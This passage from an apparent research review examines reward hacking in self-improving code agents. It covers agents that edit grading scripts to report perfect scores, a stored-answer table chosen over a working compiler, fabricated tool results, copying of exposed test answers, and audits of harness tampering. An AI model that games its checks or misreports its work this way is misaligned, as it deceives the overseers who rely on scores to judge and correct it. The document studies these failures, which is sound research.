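By score alone, the search would have returned node 114 as its best agent. The modification looks like routine tidying, and the code comments describe it that way. Nobody knows whether the model wrote it to defeat the check, but selection would favour it either way. Zhang and colleagues caught it because DGM records every change in a lineage. One run scored on three tasks is little evidence of how common such edits are, but it does show that hiding the checker isn't enough if the agents can still alter what the checker reads.

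### Fabrication, gaming and faulty evaluators

In this experiment, the model fabricated tool results, an evolved design gamed the score, and the evaluator treated missing markers as evidence of good behaviour. These failures have different causes and likely different remedies, though people often call them all reward hacking.

A model can fabricate results even in an agent that no search has modified, but this inflates the score only if the evaluator relies on what the agent reports. The ordinary SWE-bench score doesn't rely on those reports, because it comes from running hidden tests on the finished code. A faked test run is more likely to lower that score than raise it, since the agent may submit broken code that it has treated as tested. Selection on such a score should therefore work against fabrication.

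When an evolved design games its score, it does so through a change to the harness that is visible in the child's code. The change only works if the evaluator has a weakness, so the two problems usually occur together.

An evaluator can be faulty even when no agent games it, and its errors can lower scores as well as raise them. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from AIDE², a search that rewrites the code of an agent for machine-learning research. One task's scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final evolved agent included a small patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues find it interesting that the search repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the fault presumably lowered scores, so the repair also benefited the agent. It is therefore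 weak evidence of what the same search would do with a fault that raised scores.

### Perfect security scores for insecure code

A stronger evaluator than DGM's marker check can still reward the wrong thing. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) evolved agents on SecRepoBench, a benchmark of real C and C++ projects, each with a piece of code missing. The agent has to write the missing code without reintroducing a known security vulnerability. Unit tests check that the code works, and a real exploit checks that it is secure. The unevolved harness passed both checks on about 14 of the 30 search tasks (46.7%).

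One variant of the search reached 100% on both checks. It differed from a related setup in that the model proposing changes could read the grader's raw error output, and the search accepted any child whose functional pass rate did not fall. Yu and colleagues inspected the winning harness's logs and found that the code it produced was not secure.

Yu and colleagues don't say exactly how the code passed. It may have blocked the particular attack in each test and left the underlying weakness in place. A proof-of-concept exploit is only one attack, and raw error output could supply the details needed to stop it. The researchers give no score for the held-out result, but they report that none of the measured security carried over to other tasks.

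Luck cannot explain the rise from 14 of 30 tasks (46.7%) to all 30, since the standard deviation of the starting score is about 9 percentage points. The agents had not tampered with the grader either. Each evaluation ran in an isolated container without network access, and the system restored the scoring files after every change. Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, which used results from the same tasks whose errors the model had been reading. Their remedy is to make security a separate objective of the search.

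In a milder failure from the same paper, Yu and colleagues ran DGM on this benchmark with a single score that combined function and security, and several of the resulting agents had assumptions about the search tasks written into their code. One treated every task as the same kind of memory error, reached through the same text-decoding routine. Another contained a series of fixes that were all based on the assumption of a different error. DGM's security pass rate rose by 20 points on the search tasks but did not rise on either of two held-out sets.

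Yu and colleagues treat this as a soft form of reward hacking. Overfitting seems a better term, because the assumptions were often correct on the search tasks and may well have led to real fixes there. The perfect-scoring variant is different because its code was insecure even on the tasks where it scored 100%.

In a deliberate trial without the container and file restoration that protected the grader, the agent went straight to the evaluation script and edited it, and its reported score was 100% on every measure. GenProg needed several generations of random mutation before a program happened to delete the answer files. A language model can read the surrounding code and find the scoring script directly, so leaving that script writable is a much greater risk than it was in older searches.

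### How common is harness tampering?

These cases were found because somebody looked into a suspicious result, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. In September 2026, Wang, Zhang and Shao tried to measure this in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, using a language model to examine the changes in publicly released runs of several systems, including ADAS, AFlow, DGM and Hyperagents.

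Harness tampering is a change that compromises how a search runs, measures, records or selects its agents, or what it passes on to later iterations. For example, an edit might overwrite an agent's accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. The auditor labels each finding with the role of the affected code and the obligation that the edit violates. The role can be execution, evaluation, selection, recording or propagation (supplying material to later iterations). The seven possible obligations include measuring what one claims to measure, keeping records that match events, following the required procedure, crediting results to the right source and including everything required.

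The labels depend only on how the code changed. They ignore whether anyone intended the violation and whether it helped the agent.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Lineage not recoverable |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

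The figures for the final best agents are averages over several runs and count the findings introduced anywhere in an agent's lineage.

Sakana AI, a developer of DGM, reported that its reviews had found modifications aimed solely at improving coding ability. The DGM row seems to contradict this, but both could be true, because an edit meant to improve coding can also damage a record. Code that keeps records accounted for 30% of the DGM findings. Grouped by the obligation involved, 27% of the findings concerned records that did not match what had happened, and 22% concerned missing items. In AFlow, 48% of findings concerned results or other items credited to the wrong source. Any of these findings could be an ordinary bug with no effect on the score.

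In Hyperagents, 59% of the findings were in code with an evaluation role. The evaluation that determined selection stayed fixed in the main experiments, so some of the flagged code may have been the agent's own checks, which could mislead the agent without changing its official score.

### How reliable is the auditor?

The auditor was GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. To measure its accuracy, Wang and colleagues had another model insert pairs of edits into real recorded changes, one tampering and one harmless, at the same place and with the same apparent purpose. Luna found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. It was less reliable at explaining what was wrong. It named the right role for 40.2% of the tampering edits and the right obligation for 46.0%, with missed edits counted as errors. The breakdown of findings by type is therefore less certain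 than the total.

A false-positive rate of 6.3% sounds low, but it applies to one harmless edit, while a single iteration can contain many. If Luna flags each harmless edit independently at that rate, the share of entirely clean iterations with at least one false finding would be:

| Harmless edits per iteration | Clean iterations with a false finding |
|---|---|
| 3 | 18% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 15 | 62% |

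Three harmless edits per iteration would produce AFlow's figure, and fifteen would nearly produce DGM's. The real false-positive rate may well be lower, because the inserted harmless edits were designed to resemble tampering and most ordinary edits do not. Luna also misses about a quarter of the inserted tampering, which lowers the figures. Even so, some of the difference between systems may come from how much code each one changes per iteration.

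Wang and colleagues also checked a sample of Luna's findings on real changes by hand, but their main paper gives no accuracy figure for them. The audit's percentages are best read as the share of iterations that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of how often agents gamed their scores.

In DGM and Hyperagents, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agents after runs of 80 to 100 iterations. This doesn't show that tampering helped those agents win, because inheritance alone could produce the same pattern. At DGM's average of 1.18 findings per change, a lineage of three changes would accumulate about 3.5. To find out whether the flagged edits helped, researchers would have to remove them and score the agents again, but the audit reports no such test.

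### A search in which reward hacking fell

Selecting agents by score doesn't always make reward hacking more common. Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking at three points in an AIDE² lineage, using a type of task that wasn't part of the search. The agents had to write faster GPU kernels, which are small programs that run calculations on a graphics chip. While working, each agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train three kinds of neural network and measured how much of the speedup remained.

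Across 38 combinations of kernel and training program, the rate of reward hacking was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for an agent from the middle of the run and 32% for the final agent. The company's own human-designed agent had a rate of 39%.

The lineage went from 21 cases to 15 and then 12. The overall drop is about two standard errors if the 38 combinations are independent, but the evidence is probably weaker than that because the same kernel can appear in more than one training program. The drop from 15 to 12 could easily be chance. The measure may also include kernels that were honestly written but worked less well inside a larger program.

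A real decline is plausible because AIDE² selected agents by their results on data hidden from them while they worked, so they gained nothing from solutions that only looked good on the visible score. The final agent also added a reminder to every code-writing prompt that hidden data would determine the score and that robust solutions were preferable. Srikanth and colleagues could not determine which changes were responsible.

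At least one apparent safeguard in the final agent, a rule for penalising suspiciously high scores, probably contributed nothing. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

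## Does longer search widen the gap between score and goal?

A longer search has more time to find real improvements, but also to find flaws in its score. Weco AI, a company that builds agents for optimising code, published three studies in 2026 with seemingly conflicting evidence on which effect is larger. In two of them, the gap between score and goal often grew as a search went on. In the third, the AIDE² study, agents from later in the search hacked their scores less often.

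### Hollow gains over 100 steps

Bingchen Zhao and three co-authors tracked the problem step by step in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper. Their agent repeatedly edited a piece of code, measured the result and continued from the most promising versions. Despite the paper's title, the search improved the agent's solutions to a task and never changed the agent's own code.

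The agent ran on three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5), with three runs per task and 100 steps per run. On 43 KernelBench tasks, it tried to speed up GPU kernels under the same kind of test as in the AIDE² study. The visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was the speed of a whole training program. On 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems such as scheduling and packing, the agent saw its score on a few test cases, and the researchers checked its solution on the full hidden set.

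They counted an optimisation as a hack if it improved the visible score without improving the hidden one. A kernel optimisation was a hack if the kernel ran faster in isolation but the training program failed or ran no faster. By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench optimisations were hacks.

Some of these hacks involved exploits, such as switching off calculations that training depends on, but the definition of a hack doesn't require an exploit. Suppose a kernel takes up 2% of a program's training time. Doubling the kernel's speed shortens training by only 1%, and a small timing error could hide that gain, in which case an honest improvement would count as a hack. On ALE-Bench, a hack can simply be overfitting to the visible test cases.

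On KernelBench, the rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The paper's abstract calls these figures the percentage of reward hacking, but its results section calls them the gap between the share of tasks with visible success and the share with real success. The two measures differ if some kernels speed up training without running faster in isolation. Neither description explains why the figure at step 100 is lower than the overall KernelBench rate of 73.8%, given that every run had 100 steps.

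Part of the rise also comes from how hacking is measured. A run can count as a hack only once it has improved the visible score, and more runs do so as the search continues. If two-thirds of visible speedups were hacks at every stage, and the share of tasks with a visible speedup grew from 40% to 87%, the hacking rate would rise from about 26% to 58%. Zhao and his co-authors suggest that early steps capture most of the legitimate gains and later steps increasingly select exploits. This may be right, and it fits the theory that proxies help at first and mislead later, but the two figures alone can't distinguish it from a constant share of hacks among visible speedups. They also don't show that the code got worse at its real job, since code that is no better than the starting code can count as a hack.

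### Asking the agent to check itself

The workshop study also tested a remedy called retrospection. At certain points, the model reviewed the history of its search, including the code changes and scores, and judged whether it was exploiting quirks of the benchmark. If its verdict was yes, its later prompts included a warning. The score and the selection rule stayed the same.

| When the model reviewed its search | Hacking rate, KernelBench | Hacking rate, ALE-Bench |
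|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new best score gave the lowest rate on KernelBench and the highest on ALE-Bench. The results for random reviews are even harder to interpret. Chance doesn't easily explain a 17-point drop on KernelBench, where each figure comes from about 387 runs, but there is no obvious reason why reviews at 15% should work when reviews at 10% and 20% do nothing. The experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on retrospection.

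### Longer tasks and longer searches in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking on whole programs rather than short pieces of code. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. Held-out tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

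Nearly all agents came close to a perfect visible score, but their held-out scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

This finding is about longer tasks, but Zhao and colleagues also tracked the gap as searches on the same task got longer. It never disappeared, and with the agents Codex and Claude Code it started small and grew later in the search. The most severe cases often got worse with more steps. But when the search followed a single chain of edits and kept the version with the best visible score, the typical gap stayed fairly flat. The choice of search strategy had no consistent effect across agents. Tree search gave Codex its best held-out results but gave another agent, OpenCode,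 its largest gap.

One run, in which the task was to write a C compiler, shows how selection can widen the gap between score and goal. At one point, the search had a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Codex later produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The search selected this version, which passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones. If the search had stopped earlier, it would have returned a much better compiler.

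Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues include these failures in their measure of reward hacking, though they acknowledge that the agent wasn't deliberately gaming the tests. Many of these programs may be better described as unfinished.

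A gap can also arise because the held-out tests are harder. If each feature of a program works correctly 95% of the time, and faults are independent, the program will pass 95% of single-feature tests but only 77% of tests that combine five features. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and with a different set of tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. Nobody had optimised it against SpecBench, so this 14.5-point gap appeared without any search on the visible score. The median gap for tree search on the same task was 55 points, leaving about 40 points that search could explain.

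Adding visible tests that combine features had mixed effects. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points. Better tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but lacks a signal to do it, and they may not help when the work is too hard for it.

### Evidence from other groups

The workshop paper and SpecBench have the same four authors, all of whom also worked on AIDE². The SpecBench paper reprints the entire workshop paper in an appendix as a previous version of the work. SpecBench's main experiments add new data, using different tasks and mostly newer models. But because the papers share authors and a way of defining reward hacking, they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

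Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, provide evidence from outside Weco. They gave 13 models 34 machine-learning tasks and left the answers to the public test set where the agents could read them. After each round, a simulated user reported the public score and asked for another improvement, for up to 30 rounds. In 403 of 1,326 runs (30%), the agent used the answers as a shortcut, usually by copying them or training on them. In those runs, the shortcut first appeared on average around round 10 for GPT models and round 12 for Claude models, so a five-round experiment would have missed much of this behavior. As in the workshop study, the cumulative rate cannot fall as rounds are added, because a run counts as exploited after a single round of exploitation.

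More capable models exploited the answers more often in this experiment, whereas in SpecBench weaker models had larger gaps. The results probably differ because Chen and colleagues looked for shortcuts in the code, while the SpecBench gap also includes ordinary failures to build a working program, which are more common in weaker models.

Longer search can also keep producing real gains. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran an evolutionary search for solutions to 30 machine-learning competitions. They hid the test answers from the agents, scored every candidate on the same data and used a separate set to pick the final solution. The average solution ranked at the 81.5th percentile of human competitors after 24 hours and at the 83.1st after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than memorised data, caused the overfitting that earlier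 work had reported in long searches.

*Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) reports that its evolved agents' held-out scores rose at every checkpoint. But in *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026), agents that evolved without a validation check lost most of their gains. On average, they peaked 7.0 points above their starting performance and finished 0.9 points above it. Agents that evolved with the check lost only 1.5 points after their peak. Part of any such decline is an illusion, because the highest score in a noisy series is partly due to luck. But luck at the peak can't explain why four of the 12 runs without the check finished below where they had started.

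So a longer search doesn't necessarily widen the gap. Much depends on whether the search selects on a signal that the agents can exploit.

### How AIDE² selects on hidden scores

AIDE² consists of two nested searches. In the inner search, a research agent works on a task by editing code and watching a visible score. When its budget runs out, it returns one solution. In the outer search, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system then runs the rewritten agent on a fixed set of tasks, scores its solutions on hidden data and averages these scores into a grade. It accepts the rewrite only if the grade is higher than the best so far.

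The tasks cover machine-learning engineering, contest-style optimisation problems and improvements to agent harnesses. Every research agent gets the same amount of money for each task, so a rewritten agent can't win by spending more. The inner agent runs on Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively cheap model, and the outer agent runs on Claude Opus 4.7.

In an eight-day run, the outer search proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two more runs of the same procedure accepted two and four rewrites.

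The research agent never sees the hidden scores that make up its grade, but the outer search selects on that grade, so luck can inflate it like any other search score. The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by an average of about 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so one or two of the seven may have been accepted by luck. They acknowledge that a single false acceptance could send the rest of the search in a bad direction.

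The rejected rewrites are direct evidence that the hidden grade mattered. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the search rejected had beaten the current best agent on the visible scores, so a search that selected on those scores would have accepted them. Some of these disagreements must be noise, but errors at anywhere near that rate would add up quickly over 99 proposals.

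Srikanth and colleagues then tested the starting agent, the agents from steps 47 and 85, and Weco's human-designed agent on four benchmarks that the search had not used. ALE-Bench consists of contest problems, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench of tasks on research codebases. The team turned WeatherBench 2 into a task in which the agent improves a physics-based weather model. It was the only benchmark of the four from a field that the selection tasks didn't cover.

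| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Step 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-designed agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The ± figures are standard errors, and higher scores are better. Both evolved agents scored higher than the starting agent in every comparison, so the rise in the grade can't have come only from fitting the selection tasks. The weather result is striking, but it comes from one task with three runs per agent.

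The comparison between steps 47 and 85 is better evidence on the effect of search length. The outer search accepted two more rewrites between those steps. They clearly helped on ALE-Bench, while the changes on the other three benchmarks were within the margin of error. Continuing the search brought smaller and less general gains, but no clear loss.

### Why both results can be true

The workshop study ran the same agent for longer, whereas AIDE² lengthened the outer search, which changes the agent. Srikanth and colleagues gave every agent the same 20 steps when they measured reward hacking on kernels. The fall from 55% to 39% to 32% therefore compares successive agents and doesn't show how one agent's reward hacking would change over a longer run.

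The final AIDE² agent could hack less than its ancestor after 20 steps and still hack more after 100 steps than after 20. Running both agents for 100 steps would show whether the improvement lasts or the final agent just takes longer to find the same exploits.

The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable either, because they define a hack differently. The AIDE² study counted a kernel as a hack if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation, but the training program crashed or less than half of the speedup survived in training. A kernel that the agent fails to speed up can't count as a hack, so a lower rate could mean fewer speedups. That seems unlikely here, since the later agents were better optimisers on other benchmarks, but the hacking rate alone doesn't rule it out.

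### How far to trust the decline in hacking

The decline was measured on 38 combinations of kernel and training program, some of them related, and the published rates have changed once. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), a newsletter covering Weco's first announcement, reported a fall from 63% to 34%. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a company blog post, gave the same figures and also reported a rate of 42% for the human-designed agent, which is 39% in the September paper. The earlier percentages correspond to 24, 13 and 16 of 38 combinations, so the researchers may have rescored the same set. The September paper still reports a decline, but it apparently counts 21 hacks by the starting agent rather than 24.

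All three measurements also come from one lineage, where a single lucky rewrite could lower the hacking rate for every later agent. Srikanth and colleagues ran the outer search two more times but measured hacking only in the first run. Hacking could have stayed level or risen in another run.

The reminder about hidden scoring in the final agent's prompts may be one such rewrite. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, adding explicit warnings against exploitation cut the share of runs with exploitation from 100% to 8.3%. AIDE²'s reminder is milder, asking only for robust solutions, so its effect may be smaller. But if a few sentences can produce most of the reduction in hacking, developers could write them by hand instead of running an eight-day search. Adding the reminder to the starting agent and measuring its hacking rate again would be an easy way to test this.

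Weco also has a commercial interest in the result. According to a company profile by AI Engineer, Zhengyao Jiang and Yuxiang Wu, who co-wrote the study, are Weco's chief executive and chief technology officer, and the company raised $8 million in seed funding in 2025. They also co-wrote the workshop paper and SpecBench, whose findings are much less favorable to this kind of product. The search that selected a table of stored answers over a working compiler used AIDE, Weco's own algorithm.

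## Do evolved agents improve on tasks the search never saw?

Evolved agents usually improve on tasks the search never saw, but by less than on the search tasks, and much of the gain can disappear on a different benchmark. The evolved AIDE² agents are among the more favourable cases, since they beat their starting agent on all four outside benchmarks.

### Overfitting without gaming

An agent can overfit without exploiting any flaw in the tests. Suppose 10 of 50 search tasks involve awkward date formats, and the agent fails them. The model that proposes changes reads about those failures and adds a page of advice on dates to the prompt. The advice is correct, and the score rises because the agent handles dates better. On most other tasks the page is useless, and on some it may distract the agent. Selection only penalises harm that shows up on the search tasks, so harm elsewhere can build up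 unnoticed. After many such edits, the agent has become tuned to the search tasks, although each edit looked sensible.

In Xu (2026), *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, a model solves tasks from five benchmarks and then edits the harness it runs on. In early trials without a limit on new code, the harness accumulated patterns that held only for individual tasks, so Xu capped the number of lines each edit could add. The published method keeps any new version that passes a few engineering checks, whatever its score. If the early trials did the same, reading about past failures is enough to cause overfitting, even without selection by score.

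Researchers use three kinds of test to find out how far a gain extends:

| Test | What a lost gain would suggest |
|---|---|
| New tasks from the same benchmark | Luck, or a fit to the particular search tasks |
| Another benchmark | A fit to the first benchmark's format, tools or subject |
| Another model | A fix for one model's weaknesses |

### DGM beyond its search tasks

DGM's best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to guide the search. Zhang and colleagues then ran the starting and best agents on the full benchmark, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

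The full benchmark has 225 tasks, including the 50 search tasks. If both agents solved as many of those 50 as before, the success rate on the other 175 rose from about 14% to 29%. That gain is roughly 60% of the 24-point gain on the search tasks.

Selection luck, rather than overfitting, could explain the missing 40%. A score of 38% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, and the search picked this agent because its score was high, so luck alone could produce a 9-point drop. Zhang and colleagues also ran DGM three times on Polyglot, and the scores averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The search therefore reaches about that score reliably, but the score may still be too high, because selection can inflate the winner's score in every run.

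DGM's test on another benchmark is more impressive. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, only four tasks fewer than the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. So a search that had never seen Polyglot achieved most of the Polyglot gain. The Polyglot agent solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent, but that difference is nine tasks in 200 and could be chance.

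Zhang and colleagues also gave the evolved harnesses to models that had not powered the agents' benchmark runs during the search:

| Harness evolved on | Model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
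| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The paper concludes that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, although the tests apparently reused the 200 tasks from the search and changed only the model. The Polyglot results barely support it, because the gain was only about one point, or three tasks.

The results probably differ because a better harness helps a model only as much as the old one limited it. On SWE-bench, all three models did badly with the starting agent's crude tools, while on Polyglot only o3-mini did. The Claude models already solved a third of the Polyglot tasks with the starting harness, and the evolved harness mostly brought o3-mini up to their level.

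### Which models gain from a better harness?

In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the model that writes harness changes from the model that uses them. They combined seven models in these two roles on three benchmarks. The agents attempted tasks in sequence, and each task counted towards the score before the writing model saw its results, so a gain couldn't come from having already seen the same task.

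The choice of model to write the changes made little difference. On any one benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points. Even Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, wrote changes about as useful as those of Claude Opus 4.6.

The choice of model using the harness mattered much more. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points from a starting score of 20.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6 points from 74.2%. The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, gained only 4.4 points from 3.6%. It had room to improve but often failed to use the harness's features. On a benchmark built around skills (written procedures that an agent can load), it loaded one in only 25% of its runs, compared with about 96% for the strongest models.

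These gains are slightly inflated, because Lin and colleagues report each user's best result across three writers. The pattern also varies by benchmark. On the skills benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, at 15.1 points. Because every pair of models developed its own harness, the study doesn't measure how well a finished harness works with a new model. It does suggest that developers should remeasure the harness's benefit when they upgrade their model.

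### Sixteen lineages, eight attempts per task

In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four search methods under the same conditions. Two of them, GEPA and Hyperagents, appear earlier in this report, though this version of GEPA could edit more than prompts. Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) has a model write a debugging report on each task, then makes one testable change. A-Evolve turns past behaviour into reusable guidance and accepts a child only if it beats its parent on validation tasks.

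Each of the four methods ran once on every combination of two harnesses and two benchmarks, which gives 16 lineages. MiniSWE is a small harness whose source code the search could edit. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and the search could change only its outer layers, such as prompts, skills and configuration. τ³-Banking has 97 bank customer-service tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks that an agent solves through a command line. All agents ran on GPT-5.4.

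Wang and colleagues ran the starting agent and the final agent of each lineage eight times on every task. For a benchmark with N tasks, let Y be 1 if the agent succeeds on task n in attempt i, and 0 otherwise. They report two measures:

- Avg@8, or reliability, is the sum of all the Y values divided by 8N. It is the average success rate.
- Pass@8, or coverage, is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in eight attempts.

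An agent that solves each task half the time has 50% reliability and probably near 100% coverage. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 50% on both.

The table shows the percentage-point changes from the starting agent to the final agent, with reliability before the slash and coverage after it.

| Method | Banking, MiniSWE | Banking, Codex | Terminal, MiniSWE | Terminal, Codex |
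|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | +5.4 / +11.3 | +5.9 / +6.2 | +4.4 / +1.1 | +2.1 / +1.1 |
| Hyperagents | +5.2 / +3.1 | +6.6 / +9.3 | +1.8 / −1.1 | +2.7 / −3.4 |
| A-Evolve | −1.2 / +1.0 | −2.2 / +1.0 | +2.1 / 0.0 | −2.0 / −2.2 |
| GEPA | +0.8 / +4.1 | −0.8 / −3.1 | +2.7 / +2.2 | −1.8 / −3.4 |

Reliability rose in 11 of the 16 lineages and coverage in 10. AHE and Hyperagents improved reliability in every lineage, while A-Evolve and GEPA improved it in three of eight lineages combined. These figures include the tasks that guided the search, so they are closer to search scores than to held-out scores.

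### Lost tasks and higher costs

Each of the 16 final agents failed all eight attempts at some tasks that its starting agent had solved at least once. Each agent lost between 2 and 10 tasks this way and gained between 1 and 15. With Hyperagents and MiniSWE on the banking tasks, the agent gained 13 tasks and lost 10, while its reliability rose by 5.2 points.

Some of this turnover is due to chance. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 57% probability of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If a benchmark contains 20 such tasks, two sets of eight attempts by the same agent would show about five tasks gained and five lost. Comparing two sets of runs by the starting agent would show how much turnover to expect from chance alone.

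A few changes are too large for that explanation. On a Terminal-Bench task that required recovering a damaged database, the starting agent failed all eight times and GEPA's final agent succeeded seven times. In the logs that Wang and colleagues compared, the starting agent lost the original log file while inspecting it, and the evolved agent made a copy first. On a drawing task, the starting agent succeeded six times and the same evolved agent only once. A difference that large could occur by chance somewhere among nearly 1,500 comparisons, but the evolved agent's program had a real fault in the failure they inspected, because it relied on a file that was missing from the test environment.

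Eight of the 11 more reliable agents had a higher average cost per attempt than their starting agent, and the three exceptions all used MiniSWE on Terminal-Bench. A higher cost per attempt can still mean a lower cost per success. On the banking tasks, AHE raised MiniSWE's cost per attempt from $0.78 to $0.89, but its cost per success fell from about $2.84 to $2.71. The evolved agent also covered more tasks in four attempts than the starting agent did in eight. But for Codex on Terminal-Bench, both AHE and Hyperagents raised the cost per success.

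### From training tasks to other benchmarks

Wang and colleagues split each benchmark into 50 training tasks, 19 or 20 validation tasks, and 20 or 27 test tasks that the search never used. Reliability on the test tasks rose in 10 of the 16 lineages. They also ran the final agents on benchmarks from outside the search, testing the banking agents on τ²-bench (customer service for shops, airlines and telecoms) and the Terminal-Bench agents on DeepSWE (long programming tasks).

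The study publishes each group's contribution to the gain on the whole benchmark. Converted into changes within each group of tasks and averaged over lineages, the reliability figures are:

| Methods | Training tasks | Test tasks | Another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHE and Hyperagents (8 lineages) | +5.7 | +3.5 | +0.1 |
| A-Evolve and GEPA (8 lineages) | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

AHE and Hyperagents kept about 60% of their training gain on new tasks from the same benchmark, much like DGM on Polyglot. They gained only about 2 points on the validation tasks, whose scores they don't use to guide the search. Chance can easily move a single lineage's test result by 3 or 4 points, so the better evidence is that seven of these eight lineages improved on the test tasks. This is still weaker evidence than eight independent results would give, because lineages with the same benchmark and harness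 share one measurement of the starting agent.

The average gain on the outside benchmarks was close to zero, with individual results between −2.3 and +3.1 points. Reliability on τ²-bench rose for all four MiniSWE agents and fell for three of the four Codex agents. On DeepSWE, reliability fell for all four MiniSWE agents and rose for two of the Codex agents.

Coverage behaved differently. It fell in seven of eight cases on τ²-bench, but by no more than a point, and the starting agents already covered over 96% of those tasks. On DeepSWE, where there was more room to improve, it rose in seven of eight cases, by 1.8 to 8.0 points. Three of the MiniSWE agents solved a wider range of DeepSWE tasks but succeeded less often overall. A user might prefer them if they can check several attempts, but not if they need the first one to work.

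Researchers can overfit to a benchmark too. Wang and colleagues used their findings to design a variant of A-Evolve, which had the highest reliability in all four settings. But the design drew on results from the same two benchmarks they evaluated it on, including some results from the test tasks. They report no results for it on τ²-bench or DeepSWE.

### How consistent are the held-out gains?

Xu's experiments also found moderate gains on new tasks, but not for every model. The search began with a 49-line harness and used training tasks from five benchmarks, with separate tasks from each held out for testing. On the held-out tasks, GLM-5.3 gained 5.3 points and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.0. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, within the margin of error, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored lower than it had with the starting harness.

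Xu ran the search three times with GPT-5.6 Sol. The final averages were 60.7%, 61.0% and 60.2%, each more than 4.5 points above the starting average. The gain is unlikely to be luck, especially because the method doesn't pick a winner by score.

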